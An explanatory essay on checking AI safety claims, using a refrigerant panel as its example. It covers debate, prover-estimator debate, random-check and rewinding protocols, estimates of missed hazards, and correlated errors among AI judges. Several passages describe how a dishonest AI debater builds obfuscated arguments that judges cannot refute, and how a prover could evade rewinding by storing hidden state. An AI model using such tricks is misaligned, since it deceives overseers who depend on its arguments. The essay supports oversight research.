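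A drug developer can be pleased if one idea in three works, and loses little by missing other good ones. A safety panel, however, needs to know how many serious harms the system failed to mention, and a list of successful discoveries doesn't show that.

### Predicting results that nobody has published

Models can sometimes predict results without any debate. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict 476 effects measured in 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. That year, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed language models and neuroscientists pairs of research summaries, one genuine and one with altered findings. The models picked the genuine summary 81 percent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 percent.

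These models did more than recall the answer. But most new experiments resemble old ones, so a model can do well by extending familiar patterns. That would help with a refrigerant that behaves like similar chemicals, but much less if it does harm in a way none of them has. The researchers also supplied the questions, as in the debate experiments.

Forecasts of real events suggest that new data matters. ForecastBench tests people and models only on events that have not yet happened. In results from October 2025, experienced human forecasters still outperformed the best models, though by less than before. Good forecasters follow the news, so their accuracy does not come from reasoning alone.

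### A test that separates discovery from recall

A better test of foresight would use hazards that scientists reported only after the model's training data ended. Experimenters could choose forty substances with such hazards and forty similar ones with no known harm. They would give the model each substance's safety file from before the discovery and block its internet access. They would limit it to ten specific warnings per substance, since a model that warned of everything would eventually be right. Its warnings about the substances with no known harm would show how often it raised false alarms.

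To find out what produced any success, the experimenters could compare four arrangements:

- One copy of the model works alone.
- Fifty copies work separately, and the experimenters pool their warnings and select ten by a fixed rule.
- Several copies debate, using as much computing in total as the fifty separate copies.
- The same debate takes place, but the debaters may order one laboratory measurement.

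If fifty copies of a model working separately find more hazards than one copy, the gain comes from extra computation. If a debate finds more than the fifty copies do, the arguing itself has helped. Any further improvement after the measurement comes from new data.

Before the test, specialists would decide whether each hazard followed from the file or depended on a later observation. Debate should help mainly with those that followed from the file. If it helped as much with the others, then most likely the specialists had sorted them wrongly or the answers had leaked into the training data. A leak is a real danger because scientists often discuss a suspected harm for years before anyone confirms it.

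There may also be too few new hazards for a firm result. Experimenters could add invented chemicals that follow rules known only to them and remove chosen facts from the file, such as the one about the microbe in the XOR example. They would then know exactly which harms could be derived. However, success with invented chemicals might not carry over to real ones.

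## Refusing a safety claim that nobody can refute

Debate and extra computing may not reveal every harm that follows from the file, but the refrigerant panel can change what it does when they reveal none. In an ordinary debate, the designer wins if the critic finds no fault, and the panel approves the refrigerant. The panel could instead require the designer to show that the refrigerant is safe, and refuse approval if the argument does not establish this, even when nobody can say what is wrong with the argument. It would then need a way to tell good arguments from bad ones without anyone finding the flaws. Researchers began to look for such rules after debate failed in a particular way.

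### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters found various tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something vague and later claim that it meant whatever was convenient, so the new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. But the researchers had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which everyone knows or suspects that a step is wrong but nobody can find it.

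A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the fault lies. The debater looks for a related claim that an honest person might also make. The claim should probably be true if the debater's answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. The debater uses this claim to support the answer, then repeats the process. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

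Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. One simple test uses the fact that if *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The factors of 91 are easy to find, but nobody knows a fast way to factor the product of two random primes with hundreds of digits each.

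Suppose a debater claims that such a product is prime. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows from a test that at least one of the ten claims is false, but must choose one to dispute. If it chooses the wrong range, it disputes a true claim. An opponent that could always choose correctly would be able to factor the number.

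The judge cannot side with whoever says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Every step the judge checks in the sound argument will be right, but so will almost every step in the flawed one. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through the prime-number trick, since finding factors is known to be hard, but they found no such clue in the physics arguments. Honest arguments were also long. Two they had written out less than halfway already had about 30 steps each, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step. If 30 steps each have a 99 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all are right is only 74 percent.

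The debaters would avoid the problem if they could write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be short in a form that AI systems can judge and far too long to write out in a form that people can judge. The debaters can then show the judge only a small part of it, and the flaw may be in the rest.

Barnes and Christiano wanted to learn everything a model knows, so they focused on harms that come from "misalignment rather than incompetence." But an honest argument can also have a hidden flaw. For example, the refrigerant's designer may sincerely believe a ten-part argument for safety in which one part is false.

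### A debate about probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out the current form of prover-estimator debate in July 2026. In this method, nobody has to find the flaw in an argument. One AI system, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The prover then has to show that these probabilities are wrong. The estimator is a little like an experienced program reviewer, who may not find a fault but can often tell where faults are likely and ask for more tests.

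The debate has the following steps:

1. The prover gives its answer, for example that the refrigerant is safe, and the estimator gives the probability that this is true. The prover receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims. A fixed rule determines whether the claim is true, given which subclaims are true.
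3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together with the fixed rule, these imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction that the prover named, the prover earns a reward in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays a penalty.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two systems repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
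5. Once a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it. The prover gains or loses the difference between this verdict and the estimator's last probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Rewards grow by a fixed factor in each round, so the person's verdict counts most. An estimator that starts with a badly wrong probability can either correct it later, which lets the prover gain from the inconsistency, or keep it until a person exposes the error.

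Suppose the estimator can detect that one of ten subclaims is false, but neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. This is consistent with rating the whole claim false, so the prover earns nothing in step 3. The prover then chooses a subclaim. It is probably true, in which case the estimator's probability is off by 0.1. If the prover splits this subclaim into ten parts in the same way, there is a 10 percent chance that one of them is false, or 1 percent for each part. The estimator's error on a true part is then at most 0.01.

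When a person finally judges one of these parts, the prover has a 99 percent chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1 percent chance of losing 0.99, so on average it gains nothing. It can gain on average only if it knows where the estimator's doubt is misplaced. The estimator can therefore win without finding the flaw.

### What the prover and the estimator can each guarantee

The result depends on how far small errors about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. Let *z* be the correct answers to the subclaims and *M*(*z*) the conclusion that the fixed rule draws from them. Now replace *z* with answers *z′* that may contain mistakes, where each subclaim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the argument *ρ-stable* if, for every *ε* and every pattern of mistakes that meets this condition,

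P[*M*(*z′*) ≠ *M*(*z*)] ≤ *ρε*

In words, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most *ρ* times the chance of a mistake about any one subclaim. In their example, two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and the rule is to follow the majority. To change the conclusion, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so *ρ* is 4.

A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true is more sensitive to mistakes. If exactly one of the ten is wrong each time, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each subclaim has only a 10 percent chance of being wrong. But the conclusion is always wrong, so *ρ* is 10.

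Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate in which the prover splits the claim *d* times. The completeness result protects an honest prover. Suppose that it can answer every subclaim correctly in all but a fraction *γ* of cases, and that its arguments are *ρ*-stable in all but a fraction *γ*. Then, in at least 1 − 2*γ* of cases, its expected payoff is at least

1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹

whatever the estimator does. The soundness result limits what a dishonest or mistaken prover can earn. For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

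P[the prover's answer is correct]/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*

where *η* is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computing. A prover that is right 80 percent of the time therefore earns, on average, at most about 80 percent of the payoff guaranteed to an honest one. This gives it a reason to become more accurate. Developers can also see from the payoffs whether training has worked.

An earlier version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability by conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given information about others. The corrected definition uses the overall chance of a mistake about each subclaim, as above. Three of the six researchers found and fixed the error.

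The soundness result doesn't give developers a practical way to obtain the estimator. The proof adjusts the estimator's probabilities until the prover can no longer tell them from the truth, but each adjustment requires knowing the truth, which would take an exponential amount of computing. So the proof shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, and developers would have to find one by ordinary training. That size may still be large, because the proof's upper limit includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ* for *q* subclaims in each round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

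### Why a true argument can fail

Completeness depends on stability because an estimator can attack a delicate argument for a true claim by spreading small doubts over its parts. Soundness does not depend on stability, since the estimator can still win on average when the prover gives a delicate argument for a false claim.

Suppose the refrigerant is safe, and the prover shows this by excluding ten routes to harm, each of which depends on ten smaller facts. The estimator wrongly answers that the refrigerant is harmful. It then assigns a 10 percent doubt to each route and a 1 percent doubt to each fact under the chosen route. These figures are consistent with its original answer, so the prover receives no reward until a person confirms one of the facts, at which point it receives 0.01. If the estimator had answered correctly from the start, the prover would have received only the opening reward,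 1/*ρ*³.

The table shows the prover's payoff in each case. The panel chooses *ρ* when it sets the rules.

| Value of *ρ* in the rules | Estimator accepts the true claim | Estimator wrongly doubts the true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/1000 | 1/100 |
| 4 | 1/64 | 1/100 |

Because the prover's gain is the estimator's loss, the estimator prefers whichever outcome gives the prover less. It does better by accepting the truth when *ρ* is 10, but by doubting it when *ρ* is 4, and the prover then gets less than the 1/64 that a stable argument would guarantee. The panel cannot distinguish these doubts from those the estimator would have about a harmful refrigerant with one hidden flaw, so it refuses the safety claim in both cases.

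Setting *ρ* to 10 allows the delicate argument, but the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is then only a thousandth of the maximum value of a person's verdict. Developers would also need about *ρ*ᵈ debates, or 100, to get a useful training signal. That is no better than picking facts at random in an ordinary debate, since there are only 100 facts. An argument with *ρ* equal to 4 would need only about 16 debates.

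Safety claims tend to be delicate because one route to harm is enough to make a product unsafe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to distrust delicate arguments when each step rests on imprecise human judgement. They suggest handling exact steps separately, for instance by having a computer check mathematical proofs. The panel could check the calculations in the refrigerant file this way, but the claims about soil, water and health would remain uncertain.

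A designer can also choose a product that is easier to defend. If measurements showed that a refrigerant broke down within days into substances already common in the air, the prover could address most of the long-term routes to harm with one argument. It would have fewer subclaims to defend, and *ρ* would be smaller. Refusal by default thus gives designers a reason to look for products with simple safety arguments, but it also keeps some good products off the market.

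### When nobody suspects a flaw

In the prime-number example, the estimator knows before the debate begins that the claim is false, but in the refrigerant example it may not. Suppose that one in twenty refrigerants with equally good files later proves harmful, and nothing in the files shows which. A well-trained estimator gives each safety claim a 95 percent chance of being true. The prover always claims safety, is right 95 percent of the time, and earns about 95 percent of the honest payoff on average. The soundness result allows this, but the estimator gives the safety claim for a harmful refrigerant the same 95 percent chance as the others.

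The panel therefore has to choose how high a probability to require. It would refuse all twenty refrigerants at a threshold of 99 percent and approve all twenty at 95 percent. The debate can at least prevent the designer from persuading the estimator to drop its doubts without evidence, whereas an ordinary critic with no specific objection would have nothing to argue.

The estimator can learn to give 95 percent only if its training reflects the real rate of harm. Records of past products list a refrigerant as safe if nobody has discovered the damage it does. An estimator trained on such records would learn to be too confident, yet it would appear accurate when developers tested it against them.

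The soundness result is also an average over a known range of cases. If one refrigerant in a thousand has a new kind of structure, the estimator could be wrong about all of them and the average would hardly change. Yet these may be the refrigerants most likely to cause unforeseen harm. The panel would know that the method usually works, but not whether it works for the molecule under review.

The prover-verifier games that Cem Anil and colleagues developed in 2021, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, had a different purpose. Zhang and colleagues report that the 2024 training made the models' solutions easier for people to check when time was short. This helps when a model has a correct solution and explains it badly, but it does not teach an estimator how much to allow for a flaw that nobody has found.

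Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave training language models for prover-estimator debate to future experiments. They recommend training the estimator several times for each change to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

### Checking a random part of the argument

The panel could also check parts of the argument at random, since this can uncover a flaw that nobody suspects. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that does this, with a guarantee that holds for each individual claim instead of on average.

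The prover again splits its claim into subclaims, but now it says which of them are true. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in these answers, using a measure equivalent to *ρ*. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, giving a higher chance to those that matter more to the conclusion. They repeat this *d* times, and then a person judges the remaining subclaim.

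If the original claim is false, the opponent has at least a 1/*ρ*ᵈ chance of exposing the prover in each run. Suppose a claim rests on a majority of 99 scientific papers, and the prover says that two-thirds of them support it. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of those papers must be wrong or not support it, so the opponent has at least a 25 percent chance of finding one by picking at random. If the prover says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one such paper could reverse the conclusion, and the prover loses without any check.

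The opponent only needs to understand the structure of the argument. It doesn't need to know more than the prover or have a well-founded opinion about which subclaim is false. This suits the refrigerant panel, because the guarantee covers new kinds of molecules as well as familiar ones.

The saving depends on how delicate the argument is. The table compares two false claims, each of which the prover splits twice. It shows how many runs give a 95 percent chance of exposing the prover.

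| Type of claim | *ρ* | Facts at the lowest level | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of 99 subclaims support it, and likewise for each subclaim | 4 | 9,801 | 47 |
| It needs all of 10 subclaims, each of which needs all of 10 facts | 10 | 100 | 299 |

For the second claim, the panel would do better to check all 100 facts. Li and colleagues prove that when human judgement is available only as answers to separate questions, any method that is right at least 95 percent of the time needs at least 0.9*ρ*ᵈ judgements. For the ten-by-ten safety claim, that is 90 of the 100.

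Chen and colleagues do without the opponent. In one of their protocols, the prover commits to a complete list of the questions its argument depends on, with an answer to each, and a cryptographic code prevents it from changing the list later. The prover then shows that its conclusion follows from the list, and the verifier checks some of the answers at random. The conclusion must be *robust*, meaning that errors in a small fraction of the answers would not change it. If it is robust to errors in 1 percent of the answers, a false conclusion requires errors in more than 1 percent, and 299 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

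This protocol does not assume that either of two AI systems is truthful, and it also works if the prover's mistakes are unintentional. But an impossibility proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which Chen and colleagues cite, still rules out a shortcut for conclusions that depend on every answer. A second protocol requires only one check by the verifier and does not require the conclusion to be robust, but the answers must follow a simple algebraic pattern, and nobody has shown that human judgements do.

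Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust by repetition, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional slips, but it doesn't make a ten-route safety claim robust in the protocol's sense. If three people judge each route, two wrong answers about the same route, or 7 percent of the thirty answers, can reverse the conclusion. If one person judges each route, one wrong answer can reverse it, which is 10 percent of the answers.

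A verifier can also use its control over the computer that runs the AI system. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier saves the prover's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The prover cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first question. This has the same effect as making the prover commit to all its answers in advance, but needs no cryptography.

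A cheating prover has at most a one-in-three chance of success in a single run, and less than half a percent in five. In their main experiment, Guan and colleagues used a handwritten-digit recogniser as the source of answers. The verifier consulted it about 76 times, whereas running the largest computation directly would have taken about 67 million consultations. The verifier saved time overall only on computations that needed more than about seven million consultations. The method fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't restore, so it would be hard to use with an AI research system that keeps files or sends messages. It also requires a robust conclusion, so it does not help with delicate safety claims.

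Such claims become easier to check if the panel can trust whoever supplies the answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes that the source of each answer sign it with a digital signature that nobody else can forge. If a laboratory has run all 100 tests behind the safety claim and signed the results, the AI system can prove that the signed results support its conclusion. The panel can check this proof quickly without repeating any test. This works even if the claim depends on every result, and it can keep the molecule's structure secret from the panel. But the laboratory has to do all 100 tests honestly and protect its signing key, and a correctly signed result can still be wrong.

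### What counts as a true answer

The theory behind these protocols relies on a human-judgement oracle, a formal stand-in for asking a person a small question. Zhang and colleagues note that formal work on debate and single-prover protocols treats the person's answer as correct by definition. The guarantees therefore concern agreement with human judgement, whether or not that judgement is right.

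In 1930, most chemists would probably have agreed that a gas that hardly reacts with anything does no damage when it escapes. An honest prover could have used this belief in its argument for CFCs, and a random check would have confirmed it. If everyone shares a belief, the protocols treat it as a fact. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgement among the problems a full safety case based on debate would still have to solve.

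Even small questions can be hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could spot some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is a problem for any protocol whose outcome depends on one person's view of one step.

Zhang and colleagues allow for such mistakes in their protocol, and a claim fails by default if the reviewer runs out of time before it has passed enough checks. Their limit on the chance of accepting a false claim applies to each claim separately, and it requires someone to first justify a figure for how often a false claim passes a single check. Nobody can justify that figure if the reviewer is mistaken and all the available records contain the same error.

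An experiment can replace a person's opinion. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of a laboratory test of a drug candidate's toxicity. If the refrigerant argument includes a claim about soil microbes, the panel could test it with real soil and learn something that nobody knew. The number of checks then becomes a practical problem, because reading 90 entries in a file might take a week, but the panel may not be able to run 90 soil experiments in six months.

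Each protocol also needs a way to get from the individual answers to the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider only questions for which a checkable proof exists, whether the answer is yes or no. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees at the start how the subclaims determine the conclusion. Chen and colleagues ask how people can supervise an AI system on a task they have only an "obscure understanding" of, but their protocols require a full description of the computation.

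Mathematicians have an exact definition of a prime number, so they can say which ranges a proof has to cover, but nobody has a comparable rule for deciding that a refrigerant is safe. The panel can agree to treat it as safe if all ten routes to harm are excluded, and hold the designer to that standard. But if the list is missing an eleventh route, the refrigerant may do harm even if all ten subclaims are true.

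## Estimating what a safety argument has missed

The designer of the refrigerant has ruled out ten ways it could cause harm, and the panel wants to know whether there are others. The panel cannot examine one that nobody has identified, but it can try to estimate how likely the safety argument is to be wrong and how many hazards the list is missing.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report that puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion gives the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the overall risk, which also depends on what happens if the argument is unsound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

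P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the claimed risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in ten thousand if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, to the overall risk. The claimed risk adds only one in a billion, so the overall risk is about a hundred times the claim. If the designer refined the same argument until the claimed risk fell to one in a trillion, the overall risk would hardly change.

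According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. At that level, the overall risk depends entirely on whether the reasoning is right. The narrow margin in LA-602, the wartime physicists' report on igniting the air, depends on its reasoning in the same way.

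An error in an argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than claimed, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed risk is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher. Correcting for possible errors matters much less for ordinary risks. If the designer admitted a 10 percent risk of crop damage, a small chance of an error in the argument would barely change the figure.

Estimates of how often arguments are flawed vary widely. Ord and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues, who estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This probably understates the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found mistakes in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British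 Medical Journal*. This probably overstates the rate, because most of the mistakes were rounding or copying errors that need not affect a paper's conclusion.

Longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, with an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the claimed risk.

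The argument did have a flaw that the experts missed. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and stars have survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only ever observe a planet that has survived, so they would have much the same evidence even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the experts' conclusion held.

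The hardest number to estimate is the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues show how much it matters with an example about the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, and the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good argument for a figure that low, though they did not claim the true figure was higher.

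Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action whose safety is unproven. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe, but they say no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. The refrigerant is different because people know of ways a gas released worldwide can do harm, as CFCs did.

### Finding the weak part of an argument

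Ord and colleagues separate three things that can fail: the general theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. A missing eleventh route is a failure of the model, because the designer left part of the world out of it. Rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal this. Their example of a model failure is the story that the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked lithium-7. The later calculations at Los Alamos and Livermore contradict that story, so the example seems to be wrong, but the paper's general argument does not depend on it.

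A second argument can reduce the risk if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments, with each later one covering cases in which the one before it fails. It first argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case similar black holes from cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of certain dense stars showed that they could not consume the Earth quickly.

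If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, both are flawed one time in a million. But suppose both also rely on an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false. The chance that both fail is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. For example, the refrigerant's designer could offer one argument from simulations and another from similar chemicals, but both might assume that soil microbes don't act on the breakdown product.

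### Counting hazards that nobody listed

The panel can also compare lists from separate reviewers to estimate how many hazards they all missed. Biologists use this method, *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch another sample. If half the animals in the later sample have marks, the biologists infer that they marked about half the population. With *n*₁ animals in the first sample, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both, the estimated population is

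*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose two independent teams list 20 and 15 hazards for the refrigerant, with 10 in common. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, so it seems to find about two-thirds of all hazards. If its 20 hazards are two-thirds of the total, the total would be about 30. Together the teams listed 25 different hazards, so they probably missed about 5. The safety argument is therefore almost certainly incomplete, and the panel now has to judge how serious the missing hazards might be.

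The estimate depends heavily on the overlap between the lists.

| Hazards on both lists | Different hazards listed | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27 | 37.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 14 | 21 | 21.4 | 0.4 |

The panel could move from the top row to the middle one just by matching two more pairs of entries, for example by deciding that "damage to soil life" on one list and "lower harvests" on the other are the same hazard. The bottom row shows a greater problem. The teams may share 14 hazards because there are few others to find, but also because they studied the same textbooks or used the same AI system. In that case, there could be another 40 hazards that neither team would notice, and the estimate would still be 21.

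Even when the teams work independently, the formula will underestimate the total if some hazards are much harder to notice than others. Suppose there are 20 obvious hazards, each of which a team has a 90 percent chance of finding, and 40 obscure ones, each with a 10 percent chance. On average, each team lists 22 hazards, and the two lists share about 17. The formula gives a total of about 29, which would mean that the teams missed about 2. In fact they missed about 33, nearly all of them obscure.

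The opposite error occurs when the teams look in different places. A toxicologist and an atmospheric scientist may find no hazards in common, in which case the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. The panel would need at least two reviewers in each field for the method to work well.

### What happened in software inspections

Software engineers have tested the method on documents whose fault counts they later learned. In 1972 Harlan Mills suggested a variation in which engineers plant known faults in a computer program before testing it. If the testers find 15 of 20 planted faults, they have probably found about three-quarters of the real ones too. Other engineers objected that planted faults are easier to find than real ones. The panel would have the same problem if it removed known hazards from the designer's list and asked reviewers to find them, because somebody has already thought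 of those hazards.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, used records of NASA software professionals who had separately inspected software specifications. One specification, for a cash machine, had 17 pages and 29 faults. For each document, they formed every possible group of inspectors, estimated the total number of faults from each group's lists of the faults its members had found, and compared the estimates with the known total.

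The estimates were usually too low. No formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even the best formula had a typical error above 27 percent. With four or more, formulas that allowed for some faults being harder to find than others had a median error of 5 to 16 percent of all the faults, including those the inspectors had found. If there are 30 hazards, an error of 16 percent is about 5 hazards, as many as the missed hazards the panel was trying to count.

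Briand and colleagues recommend a formula known as the *jackknife*, which uses the number of faults that only one inspector found. In its simplest form, if *k* reviewers list *S* different hazards and *f* of these appear on only one list, the estimated total is

*N* = *S* + *f* × (*k* − 1) / *k*

If four reviewers list 25 different hazards between them, and 8 of these appear on only one list each, the estimated total is 25 + 8 × 3/4, or 31. If many hazards were found by only one reviewer, that suggests more remain. When all the reviewers list the same hazards, the estimate is that none are missing.

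Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults because software inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. Walia and Carver (2008), in *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates*, found that the method is usable only when a document has at least 10 to 23 faults, depending on the formula. The panel could therefore apply it to a list of 25 hazards of all sizes, but not to the three or four that could cause a disaster. The survey *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* noted a lack of practical experience with the method.

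### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The panel could ask ten AI models for separate lists of hazards, but agreement among the models means little if they share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answer a question wrongly choose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Pairs that were both wrong agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also when both models were more accurate.

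Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on at least 80 percent of questions, however different their mistakes are. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more capable groups.

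Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51 percent correct and the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent.

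A recent study expresses the problem as a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, they are worth about

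*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. No number of additional models with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. The majority was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent if the judges had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time, against an expected 0.02 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

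Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. But even on sentences where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 judges, while human panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison favours people, because a human majority defined the right answer and Kohli simulated the panels by drawing ten answers at a time from the pooled human responses.

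Using models from different companies does not reliably solve the problem. Kohli's three most similar pairs all came from different companies, and a panel with the best model from each family was equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) measured how much more often pairs of models agreed on errors than they would if their mistakes were independent. The excess was 10.3 percentage points for pairs that shared a pre-training lineage and 11.6 for pairs that didn't. Training the same model again from a different random starting point also helps little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that two judges made this way had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

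All these tests used questions with a fixed set of answers or a correct solution, so none measured whether models overlook the same hazards when listing them from scratch. A 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. Creative tasks are closer to listing hazards, so the panel has a reason to expect shared omissions until someone tests for them.

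### Choosing debaters, critics and specialists

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that judges don't disagree when they all make the same mistake. Debate has the same weakness when the refrigerant's designer and its critic are copies of one model, because the critic won't raise a hazard that the model always overlooks. An estimator that developers train from the same model as the prover also has this weakness.

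The panel should therefore test critics on old safety files with known hazards, and choose the one that finds the most hazards the designer missed. Suppose the designer finds 14 of 20 hazards. One critic finds 16, but the designer also found 13 of those, so the critic adds 3. Another finds only 9, but the designer found just 4 of those, so this critic adds 5. The second critic is the better choice even though it finds fewer hazards overall, provided that it doesn't raise more false alarms than the panel can handle.

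*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, compared with 91 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98 percent. This is another reason for the panel to check every distinct warning instead of taking a vote, although the panel would need some other way to tell which warnings are right.

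In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the majority of a panel of AI judges was wrong on 319 questions. For 150 of these, removing one cluster of judges with similar errors would have corrected the verdict. The researchers identified these cases by trying each cluster and checking the result against the right answers, which people relying on a panel would not have. But those people can measure in advance which models tend to err together, and count their agreement as little more than a single opinion.

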